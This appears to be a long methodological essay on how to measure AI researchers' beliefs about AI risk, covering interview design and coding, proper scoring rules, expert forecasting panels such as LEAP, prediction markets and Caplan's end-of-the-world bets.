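Twenty of Field's 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. If they were a random sample of some larger group, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) would give the range of shares in that group compatible with the result. For a sample of n people, of whom a share p agree, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

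With p = 0.8 and n = 25, the range is 61% to 91%. Even on the most generous assumption, the result is consistent with either a modest majority or near-unanimity.

The assumption is also false. No list exists of the people Field could have interviewed, and the 25 come from groups with different opinions, in proportions that were not chosen to match the real ones. One of the workshops Field recruited from was about models that improve themselves without human supervision, and its attendees are unusually likely to take automated research seriously. Another 157 people received an invitation but did not take part. Depending on what they think, the share among all 182 invited could be anywhere from 11% to 97%.

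Field's safety contacts alone can't explain why twenty people shared the concern. Even if all ten people from the referral route were among the twenty, so were at least ten of the fifteen people recruited in other ways, or two-thirds. These researchers also expressed the worry anonymously, which refutes the claim that researchers express it only in public, when there is an audience to impress. The interviews can't establish what percentage of frontier staff share the concern. Even if all seven current employees had agreed and Field had picked them at random, up to 35% of their colleagues could still disagree.

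### Attribution, questions and recording

Before asking any questions, the interviewer has to agree with the speaker on what may be published. *On the record* means the interviewer may use the speaker's words and name. *Not for attribution* means the interviewer may use the words with a description such as "a researcher at a frontier company". Under the *Chatham House Rule*, a listener may use what someone said but not reveal who said it or where they work. *Off the record* strictly means that nothing may be published, though people often use the phrase more loosely. It is usually worth interviewing executives on the record, since outsiders can then hold them to what they said. Naming other staff adds little and may make them much less frank.

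Field promised anonymity by default and identified interviewees only by number and type of job. They could skip questions and withdraw or adjust their answers within 48 hours. These are good terms, but anonymity is hard to protect perfectly. An appendix gives the university of one participant whom the main list describes only as a doctoral student, which could help colleagues guess the name.

Interviewers can use anything from a fixed script to a list of topics. A script makes answers comparable, while a looser conversation lets people explain themselves. Aberbach, Chesney and Rockman, who wrote about interviewing political elites, asked a standard list of questions but kept the tone conversational and let people answer in their own words. They did this to put people at ease and to get complex answers where the subject needed them. Most studies of AI researchers use a similar method, called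 *semi-structured* interviewing.

Field's guide had fourteen main questions for a 40-to-60-minute interview. The first questions were about how people came to their work, the next were about how AI might speed up research, and questions about risks started only at the tenth. That order makes sense because it is hard to interpret someone's worry about a scenario without knowing what they imagine. But by the time people compared the risk of automated research with other risks, they had spent perhaps half an hour picturing it, and had discussed the idea of an "intelligence explosion" and a published scenario in which AI takes over its own development. Some of the twenty might have named a different danger if Field had opened with "What worries you about AI?"

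Recording preserves the exact words and lets a second person check the interpretation. It also makes people careful. A court can order a recording's release despite a promise of confidentiality. In 2011 prosecutors began to subpoena interviews that Boston College had recorded with former Northern Irish paramilitaries, who had expected the tapes to stay sealed until they died. AI developers are involved in plenty of litigation, so their staff have reason to ask how long a recording will be kept. Field promised to transcribe each interview within 48 hours and then delete the recording unless the interviewee wanted it kept.

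Interviewers usually give too little thought to their choice of software. Field recorded the conversations on Google's video service, transcribed them with OpenAI's Whisper or a commercial service, and used Anthropic's Claude to help analyse them. The interviewees included employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Field ran Whisper privately and removed names before Claude saw a transcript, and there is no sign that any company looked at the interviews. A nervous engineer would still prefer to be recorded with software that no AI company made.

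### From transcripts to numbers

Researchers turn interviews into counts by *coding* them, which means labelling each passage or person. Field devised most of the labels after reading the transcripts. For several of the published counts, Claude then read one anonymised transcript at a time and put the person in a category, such as "expects internal deployment" or "expects public deployment". It had to give supporting quotations and could answer that the transcript showed no clear position. This method is quick and easy to repeat, and the quotations make errors easier to find. But Field worked out the labels alone, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed.

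Agreement between coders has to be compared with what chance would produce. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two people code 25 transcripts, each labels 80% of them "worried", and they agree on 20 transcripts, or 80%. Two coders who applied the labels at random in those proportions would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38, so the label needs a clearer definition.

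The rules for coding interview answers can reverse a result. Gates asked people what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 who responded, 55 called the argument valid at some point and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. For most comparisons, the analysts counted anyone who had ever said "valid" as accepting the argument, which gives 58% acceptance. If they had counted anyone who ever said "invalid" as rejecting it, acceptance would have been at most 39%. People often argue both sides during an hour's conversation, and neither figure captures that well.

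Field's findings on secrecy have a similar problem. The study's headline figure is that 17 of 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. But of the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research, ten expected the models to stay internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. Even the ten and the six together make only 16, so the headline figure must use a looser definition. A fair summary would be "about half, and perhaps two-thirds".

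Summaries also tend to get simpler with each retelling. Field concludes that the 25 interviewees "do not disagree about whether recursive AI improvement is possible", meaning AI that builds better AI, which then does the same. But two clearly dismissed the idea, and sixteen expressed some scepticism about runaway growth.

The last step is to decide whether interviewees may review their quotations. Field allowed it. Review persuades cautious people to take part and catches mistakes, but it also lets interviewees withdraw their frankest remarks. A sensible compromise is to let them correct errors and remove identifying details, and to publish how many passages they changed. The researcher's own edits matter too. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) tidied quotations from eight interviewees by removing fillers, repetition and modifiers such as "very". That does no harm in a study of how engineers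 spend their day, but in a study of fear, shortening "I'm very worried" to "I'm worried" changes the finding.

Interviewees can be wrong even when the interviewing is careful. One of Owen's participants described a productivity gain of 20–50% over five years as an extremely optimistic upper bound. Less than two years later, Anthropic's technical staff estimated their own gain at about fourfold. Even if that estimate is too high, the participant's upper bound now looks much too low.

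### Inside and outside the companies

Field's most interesting result is the contrast between researchers at frontier companies and academics. All the company researchers had thought about automated AI research and said that their colleagues regularly discussed it. Most saw a fairly clear path to it through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would overcome, and some had hardly considered the question. One doctoral student said that someone who raised such ideas at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

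Interviewees offered three explanations. People who believe in the technology leave universities to work on it. Company staff have watched their own models beat expectations year after year. And companies depend on investors, which rewards exaggeration, while academics answer to reviewers, who reward doubt. All three could be true. Separating the first explanation from the other two would require repeated interviews, starting before people take their jobs.

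The contrast also affects how much weight the frontier interviews deserve. Several company researchers said that their leaders encouraged talk about automated research and its dangers. An employee who voices that concern is agreeing with those leaders, and may be much less open about the company's own mistakes.

### Why they build

In *Interviewing the political elite*, Lilleker (2003) calls interviews potentially fundamental to research on the motivations of people in politics, but warns that the results may not serve the researcher's intended purpose. Studies of AI researchers have barely used interviews to investigate motivation. Gates asked early interviewees what motivated them psychologically, then dropped the question from the standard list. Field asked about motivation at the start, but the published findings are about automation.

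The fullest account comes instead from Jasmine Sun, a journalist who lives in San Francisco and goes to the AI industry's parties and conferences. She has had hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier developers, some of them friends and others strangers. She described these conversations in June 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. When she asked the researchers what advice they would give a 17-year-old with average grades, almost all of them said they had no idea and expected few jobs to be left. Sun added that it is "not an uncommon belief" among researchers at these companies that AI has something like a 10% chance of killing everyone, and she then asked why they were building it.

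Sun thinks the most common answer was optimism. Researchers acknowledged the risks, but believed that AI done well would cure all disease and make goods so cheap that nobody had to work. The companies tell the public the same thing, so it is hard to know whether researchers believe it or repeat it out of habit. Sun believes the vision does inspire many of them.

Others said that somebody was going to build superintelligence anyway. They argued that if Anthropic left the race, OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on, so a worried person might as well be there to make the product safer. Whether this is a motive or an excuse depends partly on how easily the person giving it could be replaced. Sun points out that companies offer some researchers packages worth $100 million because so few people can do the work. A researcher who is offered that much can't easily claim that someone just as good would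 replace them the next day, although an ordinary engineer could.

A third motive was fear of being left behind. Many people in the industry joke about a "permanent underclass", made up of everyone who owns no share of AI when human labour loses its value. Qureshi and Truex, who interviewed Sun separately, both asked her whether people mean it. She told Qureshi on the podcast that the phrase is partly an edgy joke and that most people don't literally believe in it. But she has had many conversations with young workers who sought jobs at AI companies specifically because they were afraid of ending up in that class. This is the least flattering motive she reports, and people seldom make up unflattering reasons for what they do, so that is some evidence that it is real. However, admitting to greed is easier among friends who make the same joke.

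Sun also met a few people who didn't much mind whether humans stay in charge. At a conference where others were discussing what would happen to humanity after very capable AI arrives, one man told her he was more worried about "what if the monkeys are still running the show", by which he meant humans. He thought superintelligent machines would deserve the future more. Another said he was far more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. He was indifferent to losing human control rather than in favor of it, and might have been enjoying a thought experiment on a walk. Sun describes both men as influential in the AI world, but doesn't say that either works for a frontier developer, and she doesn't think the view is common inside the companies.

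These reports can't be turned into percentages, because we don't know how many researchers "almost everyone" is a share of. Sun (2026), in *Notes on AI, Labor, and China*, writes that her *New York Times* essay on the underclass involved more than 50 interviews, but that total includes economists and policy experts. One person may have given several of the motives, and the interviews had no common script beyond a few favourite questions. Outsiders can't check the reports either, because the researchers are unnamed and there are no public transcripts. Sun could partly solve these problems, without exposing anyone, by publishing how many researchers she asked and how many gave each answer. For now, her account is good evidence that these motives exist among AI researchers, but weak evidence about which is most common. Private papers can occasionally show whether someone gave the same reasons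 when no interviewer was present.

### Questions that resist a prepared answer

Rehearsed answers are fairly easy to spot, because several employees of one company use the same phrase or an answer follows the chief executive's latest essay point by point. This isn't proof of insincerity, since colleagues who talk a lot come to sound alike. An interviewer can test sincerity by asking for an example. Someone who says "we take safety extremely seriously" should be able to describe a time when safety delayed something they wanted.

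Reasons that people invent after the fact are harder to detect, since the speaker believes them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, they cited the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned position. Similarly, an engineer who took a job for the salary and the clever colleagues may believe three years later that they joined to make AI safe. One warning sign is a reason that depends on something the person could only have learned after joining. Interviewers can reduce the problem by asking *how* a decision happened instead of *why*, because people remember events better than causes, and asking why tends to make them defensive.

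An interviewer can also create the opinions they record. Gates presented arguments for taking AI risk seriously and asked for reactions. Five or six months later, 42 of the 82 people who answered a follow-up email said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That was a success if the aim was to start people thinking, but it makes it harder to tell what they believed before the interview. If people begin to borrow the interviewer's vocabulary, or agree more as the hour goes on, these may be signs of influence. A study with enough interviews could randomly assign people to an interviewer who is worried about AI risk or one who is sceptical of it, and compare the answers.

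Some kinds of question make all of this less likely. The last alternative below follows the political scientist Jeffrey Berry's 2002 advice to ask people to criticise their own case.

| Direct question | Alternative | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| How worried are you about AI? | What should an ordinary 17-year-old do to prepare? (Sun on 80,000 Hours) | Companies have no standard answer, and the speaker has to apply the belief to someone else's life |
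| How much could AI speed up research? | How much faster would your last big project have gone? (Forethought) | The speaker has to think through real work |
| How sure are you? | What evidence would change your mind? (Field) | The answer can be compared with later events |
| Why do you work here? | How did you come to take this job, and what else were you considering? | It asks for events, which others can sometimes confirm |
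| Is your company careful enough? | What would its best critic say, and which part is right? | Loyal staff can admit a fault without making an accusation |

Sun's question works because people answer it before they have worked out what it reveals. But the answers Sun reports are mostly about jobs, and "I have no idea" might express dread or just the modesty of someone who knows nothing about careers advice. To learn about a researcher's motives or views on catastrophe, an interviewer could ask what the researcher would say to a close friend with an offer to join the same team. Advice to take the money and leave within two years would reveal a good deal about both.

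## Scored forecasting panels

An engineer who believes the risk of catastrophe is 20% loses nothing by telling an interviewer it is 5%. Forecasting researchers try to change this by paying people according to how well their probabilities match what later happens. The payment gives people a reason to think harder and makes insincere answers cost them money. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which people forecast more accurately when their pay depended on their score. But this method works only if the payment formula is right and the answer arrives while the forecaster still cares about the money.

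### Why the honest answer pays best

On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a particular developer will delay its next model for safety reasons, yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Penalizing forecasters by the distance between forecast and outcome rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes the chance is 20% has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 if she says so, and only 0.2 if she says 0%.

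In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed squaring the distance instead. If a forecaster's credence is p and she reports r, her expected penalty under the *Brier score* is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

She can't change p(1 − p), which reflects her own uncertainty. The other part, (r − p)², is zero if she reports r = p and positive otherwise, so the honest answer has the lowest expected penalty. A payment formula with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

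Suppose the engineer believes the probability is 20%, is tempted to say 5%, and will receive $100 minus $100 times the penalty. If she says 20%, her expected penalty is 0.16 and her expected pay is $84. If she says 5%, her expected penalty is 0.1825 and her expected pay is $81.75. Lying costs her an expected $2.25, which is $100 times the square of the 15-point difference ($100 × 0.15²).

Because of that square, she loses very little money by shading her answer slightly. If a lower number makes life with her colleagues slightly easier, and she values this at 20 cents for each percentage point, her best answer is 10%, even though she believes 20%. If the researchers paid ten times as much, her best answer would be 19%. A proper scoring rule therefore guarantees honesty only from people who care about nothing but the score. Staff with valuable shares in their employer care about more than that,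 so they still need anonymity.

### Questions the money can't reach

Paying forecasters for accuracy gives them very little incentive to report tiny probabilities accurately. Under the same $100 formula, someone who believes that a disaster has a 1% chance loses about one cent, on average, by saying 0.01%. Most of the disagreement about extinction is over the difference between probabilities like these.

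Extinction poses an additional problem because the engineer can collect her payment only if humanity survives. In that case her penalty is r², so she earns the most by answering zero, whatever she believes. Even for disasters that leave survivors, a payment due in 2100 won't motivate many people who are working today.

The way organisers award prize money can also undermine a good scoring rule. Witkowski et al. (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that most real contests rank the forecasters and reward only the top. Suppose a hundred people all believe an event has a 20% chance of happening, and one prize goes to the best score on that single question. If the other 99 answer honestly, someone who says 0% wins outright if the event doesn't happen, which they all believe is 80% likely. Averaging over many questions makes such gambles less attractive but doesn't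 remove the incentive.

When nobody can check an outcome, a panel can instead score people on how well they predict other people's forecasts. In *reciprocal scoring*, for example, a forecaster might earn more the closer she comes to the median answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters. The argument for this is that evidence that convinces her should also convince other competent people who are trying to be right. If so, she can best predict their answers by giving her own best guess at the truth.

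That argument fails for someone who knows something the others don't. An engineer who has seen alarming tests of an unreleased model might believe 20% and expect the group to say 3%. She scores best by saying 3%. If everyone in the group privately believes 10% but thinks the others will say 2%, they can all report 2% and score perfectly. Bayesian truth serum partly avoids this because it also collects each person's own answer, while reciprocal scoring can leave researchers with only each person's prediction of what the others will say.

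### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the largest attempt to apply these ideas to existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, mostly in geopolitics. The tournament had four stages of forecasting and discussion, and participants could earn rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

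In the tournament's report, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and about 2%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group persuaded the other much, although the participants had four months and a financial incentive to do so. In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

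The tournament didn't sample developers, and its risk estimates predate ChatGPT. It is useful now because some of its questions have resolved, 38 of 172 by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores that September, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how both groups had badly underestimated AI.

| What AI systems achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
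|---|---|---|
| The actual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The actual score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% receives a Brier penalty of 0.95 out of 1, and a forecast of 8.6% receives 0.84. The experts were less wrong about AI, which might suggest that their fears deserve more weight too.

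The other questions make that conclusion harder to draw. Across all 38, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Experts also expected faster progress in green technology, and there they were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and in AI that happened to be right. Individual forecasters in both groups did better than educated members of the public but did not beat a formula that assumed no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur.

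Participants' scores had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, so accuracy gives little basis for choosing between the two sides. The most accurate quarter of participants was not clearly more or less worried than the rest. The scores covered only 38 questions, many unrelated to AI, so the analysis could have missed a modest relationship. More questions resolve in 2030.

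### Who sits on LEAP

The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year study that has surveyed the same people roughly once a month since June 2025. Its first three surveys drew answers from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. An expert who completes every survey in a year receives $2,000, and there are separate prizes for accuracy. LEAP scores probabilities with the Brier score and quantities with other proper scoring rules, though Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the top performers could encourage extreme answers.

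Only 20 of the 339 experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is mainly a chip maker. Under a slightly broader definition of a leading AI lab, lab staff made up 18% of the people LEAP invited but 8% of those who responded to the first survey. The organisers gave these respondents extra weight, raising their share to 16%. This corrects for their small number but doesn't make them representative of the colleagues who declined.

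Some panel members also skip questions because they have inside information. This is proper, and LEAP takes care not to mistake their unusually quick surveys for a lack of effort. But on some questions, the panel loses the answers of the people who know most.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that different groups of experts largely agree with one another. Of 408 comparisons between groups, 32 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. This counts against the idea that people in the AI industry expect much faster progress than economists do. It is weaker evidence about frontier developers, because about three-quarters of LEAP's industry group don't work for one.

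### A share mistaken for a probability

LEAP's most quoted early result was wrong as first reported. The first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The average answer for this scenario was 23%, and the white paper reported that "the average expert thinks there is a 23% chance" of it.

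The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, which is different from asking how probable each scenario is. It used this question because the forecasts can be scored by counting the panel's votes, even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was.

Two panellists can forecast the same share of the panel choosing "rapid" even if one thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely as the other does. LEAP scores this kind of question by squared error, so a panellist's best answer is the share they expect. If one panellist gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and thinks that 90% of the panel would recognise it if it came and that 15% would choose "rapid" even if it didn't, she should answer 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%. If another gives it a 25% chance, and thinks that 90% would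 recognise it and nobody would choose it by mistake, he should answer 0.25 × 90% = 22.5% as well.

Readers on an online forum spotted the problem within two weeks of publication. The institute accepted the criticism and corrected both the paper and its launch post, which now report that the average expert predicted 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario. The correction doesn't reveal what the panellists themselves believed, and some of them probably also misread the question and entered their own probability. The error affected one of eighteen questions, but that question came closest to asking how soon AI would transform the world.

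### Timelines and catastrophe in 2026

In June 2026 LEAP published its first results from repeating a question, which asked how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with 7 for a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards and 8 for a "technology of the century" such as electricity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Turnover in the panel can't explain these increases, because each average compares the same people.

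The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as a system on sale that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they agree by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

Those dates deserve some scepticism because the panel has been slow to anticipate progress that it could be scored on. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only fifteen problems, so 33% means five correct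 answers. But in the spring of 2026 something similar happened when the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before that survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Errors like these would be hard to find so quickly with an ordinary opinion survey.

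In LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts estimated the probability that AI directly causes the death of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median estimate.

| Catastrophe by the end of | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If AI progress to 2030 is rapid |
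|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Experts also gave a 62% chance that AI will cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

These are some of the most careful recent estimates from a broad group of experts, and they are well above negligible. They are also much closer to ordinary survey answers than LEAP's design suggests. Only one scenario can come true, so nobody will ever score the forecasts for the other. The project will end long before anyone can score the forecasts for 2100. Even for 2030, if no catastrophe happens, forecasts of 0.08% and 1% will get nearly the same Brier score.

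The figures also can't be combined into a single estimate of risk without each expert's credence in rapid progress and an estimate for the moderate scenario. The misreported 23% can't replace either. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance and moderate and slow progress 40% each, and agrees with the medians in the table. Her overall figure for 2100 is 3.6% if moderate progress is no more dangerous than slow progress, and 6.8% if it is as dangerous as rapid progress. The ninth survey's answers are a poor basis for saying what frontier staff think, because so few of them are on the panel.

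### Company staff beside economists and forecasters

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) recruited employees of AI companies as a separate group. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 27 of them, along with 69 economists, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Experts received $100 an hour for a questionnaire that took about eight hours, with prizes for the best written reasoning. These payments encouraged effort but, unlike LEAP's prizes, didn't depend on whether the forecasts came true.

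The main results unfortunately combine company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts". Nearly half of this group works outside the companies, so the results show only indirectly how company staff differ from everyone else. GDP growth in the table is the average annual rate over five years, and the figures are medians except in the first row.

| Forecast for the United States | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
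|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 (middle half of answers) | 7–20% | 5–20% | 5–15% | 5–25% |
| GDP growth to 2030, all things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| GDP growth in the late 2040s, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Adults working or seeking work in 2050, if progress is rapid | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth in 2050, if progress is rapid | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

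The AI experts and the economists gave rapid progress about the same chance and had identical median forecasts for growth to 2030. They differed on the long-run economic effects of very capable AI. If progress is rapid, the AI experts expected much faster growth by mid-century than the economists did, higher unemployment (8% against 6%), and a smaller share of income going to workers (40% against 45%). These differences were much smaller than the disagreement within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of slow progress at about 17% or less, while another quarter put it at 60% or more.

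The 27 employees may have been far more bullish than the policy researchers, which the combined median would hide. Only 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey, and the company group could include staff of well-funded start-ups that have never trained a frontier model. The questions were about economics, so the study can't show whether company staff are more worried about catastrophe.

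The survey does allow a rough comparison with company leaders' public statements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The median AI expert expected 8% in 2050, even after assuming that AI would surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because Amodei was describing something that could happen, while the experts gave a middle estimate. Still, if most company staff shared his outlook, a group made up mostly of them would probably have given a higher number.

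## Prediction markets, bets and asset prices

A prediction market is open to almost anyone with money, whereas a forecasting panel collects answers only from people who agree to join it. Traders choose which questions to bet on and how much to stake. On Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest sites, they buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. In December 2025, The Information reported that prices on the two sites implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce artificial general intelligence in the following year.

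### From a price to a probability

Someone who thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening values a contract that pays a dollar if it does at 20 cents. She expects to gain on average by buying it for 13 cents or selling it for 30. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the two balance, and people read the resulting price as the traders' combined probability. This works less well for distant events. If savings earn 5% a year, a 20% chance of a dollar in ten years is worth only 12 cents today.

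A market price reflects what developers in particular believe only if developers trade, their employers and the site allow it, and other traders' money doesn't far outweigh theirs. In a standard simple model, the price is the average of all traders' probability estimates, weighted by how much money each trader has. Suppose frontier staff hold 5% of the money in a market and give some AI disaster a 20% chance, while everyone else gives it 4%. A contract that pays $1 if the disaster happens will then trade at 4.8 cents. If the staff's estimate doubled to 40%, the price would rise to 5.8 cents, and an observer couldn't tell whether the staff or a few wealthy strangers had changed their minds.

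### Why extinction has no market price

A contract on human extinction would not reveal what developers believe about the risk, even if every developer traded it. As with paying forecasters, nobody would be alive to collect if extinction happened. A "yes" ticket is therefore worthless even to a developer who is certain of extinction, if she has to hold it until it settles. A "no" ticket pays in every future where she can spend money, so it is worth as much to her as a safe bond that matures on the same day, however likely she thinks extinction is. She might still buy a "yes" ticket to resell when other people become more frightened, but the price she would pay then depends on how frightened she expects them to become.

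Some sites list such contracts anyway. An old page from Manifold, where people bet play money, lists two of them as related to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, but neither price is a usable estimate of the risk. One contract, on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, stood at 7%. The other, on nearly the same question, stood at 12%, and according to its title the site would cancel it in 2027. Cancelling a market returns everyone's stakes, so traders had little reason to correct a price they thought was too high.

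### Paid now, repaid if the world survives

The usual repair is to pay the worried person first. An optimist gives her $1 today, and she repays a larger sum R after T years if humanity still exists. If she gives extinction a probability p, doesn't mind risk and could otherwise borrow or save at an interest rate r, she breaks even when

(1 − p) × R / (1 + r)ᵀ = 1, or R = (1 + r)ᵀ / (1 − p).

At 5% interest, a dollar grows to about $1.63 in ten years, so a borrower who saw no risk would repay at most that much for each dollar borrowed. A borrower who saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe that would prevent repayment would agree to repay up to 1.629 / 0.8, or about $2.04, which amounts to borrowing at 7.4% a year.

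| Credence in extinction within ten years | Most she would repay per dollar | Implied yearly interest | Yearly default risk that would justify the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.63 | 5.0% | 0% |
| 5% | $1.71 | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| 20% | $2.04 | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| 50% | $3.26 | 12.5% | 6.7% |

Lenders routinely charge extra to people who might not repay, and the last column shows how small a chance of default would produce the same rate. A rate of 7.4% could mean that the borrower gives extinction a 20% chance, or that the lender thinks the borrower has a 2.2% chance of defaulting each year. If the borrower gives extinction a 5% chance, the rate differs from that of an ordinary loan by only half a percentage point, which would be very hard to detect.

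Extinction would cancel an ordinary loan too, so she should be willing to pay 7.4% on either loan. Offering her both and comparing the terms she accepts therefore wouldn't isolate her fear of extinction. A better comparison would be between frontier staff and people of similar age and income at other technology companies.

The calculation also assumes that she spends the dollar while it is still useful. If she saves it to repay the bet, it grows to $1.63 while she owes $2.04, and she loses money in every future where money matters. A pessimist who wants to be sure she can repay may therefore refuse the bet, so a refusal is only weak evidence that someone is less worried than they claim.

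The best-known bet of this kind dates from January 2017. The economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who has long warned that AI will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan describes it as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, since $100 invested at that rate would double in thirteen years anyway.

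The terms of the bet show little about how likely either man thought doom by 2030 was. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed at 2% above inflation, accepting made financial sense only if he gave doom at least a 35% chance. If he would have had to pay 5.5% above inflation, accepting made sense whatever chance he gave it. If Caplan could earn 2% above inflation elsewhere, the bet made financial sense for him as long as he put the risk below 35%, though he calls the worry "fanciful". Yudkowsky also had a half-joking, nonfinancial motive. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and the agreement required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit this record to save the world.

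In 2026 Greg Colburn accepted $250 from Caplan on similar terms, with $500 plus inflation due at the start of 2030. Caplan (2026) writes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that nobody else had tried to make the same bet since Yudkowsky. Doubling the money in under four years implies a real interest rate of at least 19%, so this is stronger evidence of worry than the 2017 bet, unless Colburn accepted poor terms for the publicity. Caplan adds that people who took their pessimism seriously would borrow massively to enjoy their last years. That is a fair challenge to someone who is certain of doom, but an engineer who puts the chance of doom at 20% would still expect an 80% chance of having to repay the debt.

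Neither Yudkowsky nor Colburn works for a frontier developer. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, has a different bet with Caplan about whether AI will transform the world economy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if any of several conditions plausibly holds in at least one year by the end of 2044, such as world output reaching four times an agreed baseline. Caplan judges what is plausible. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan writes that Karnofsky suspects the changes will be dramatic but is undecided about whether they will be good or bad. The bet therefore supports Karnofsky's claim to expect upheaval but doesn't show how much danger he sees.

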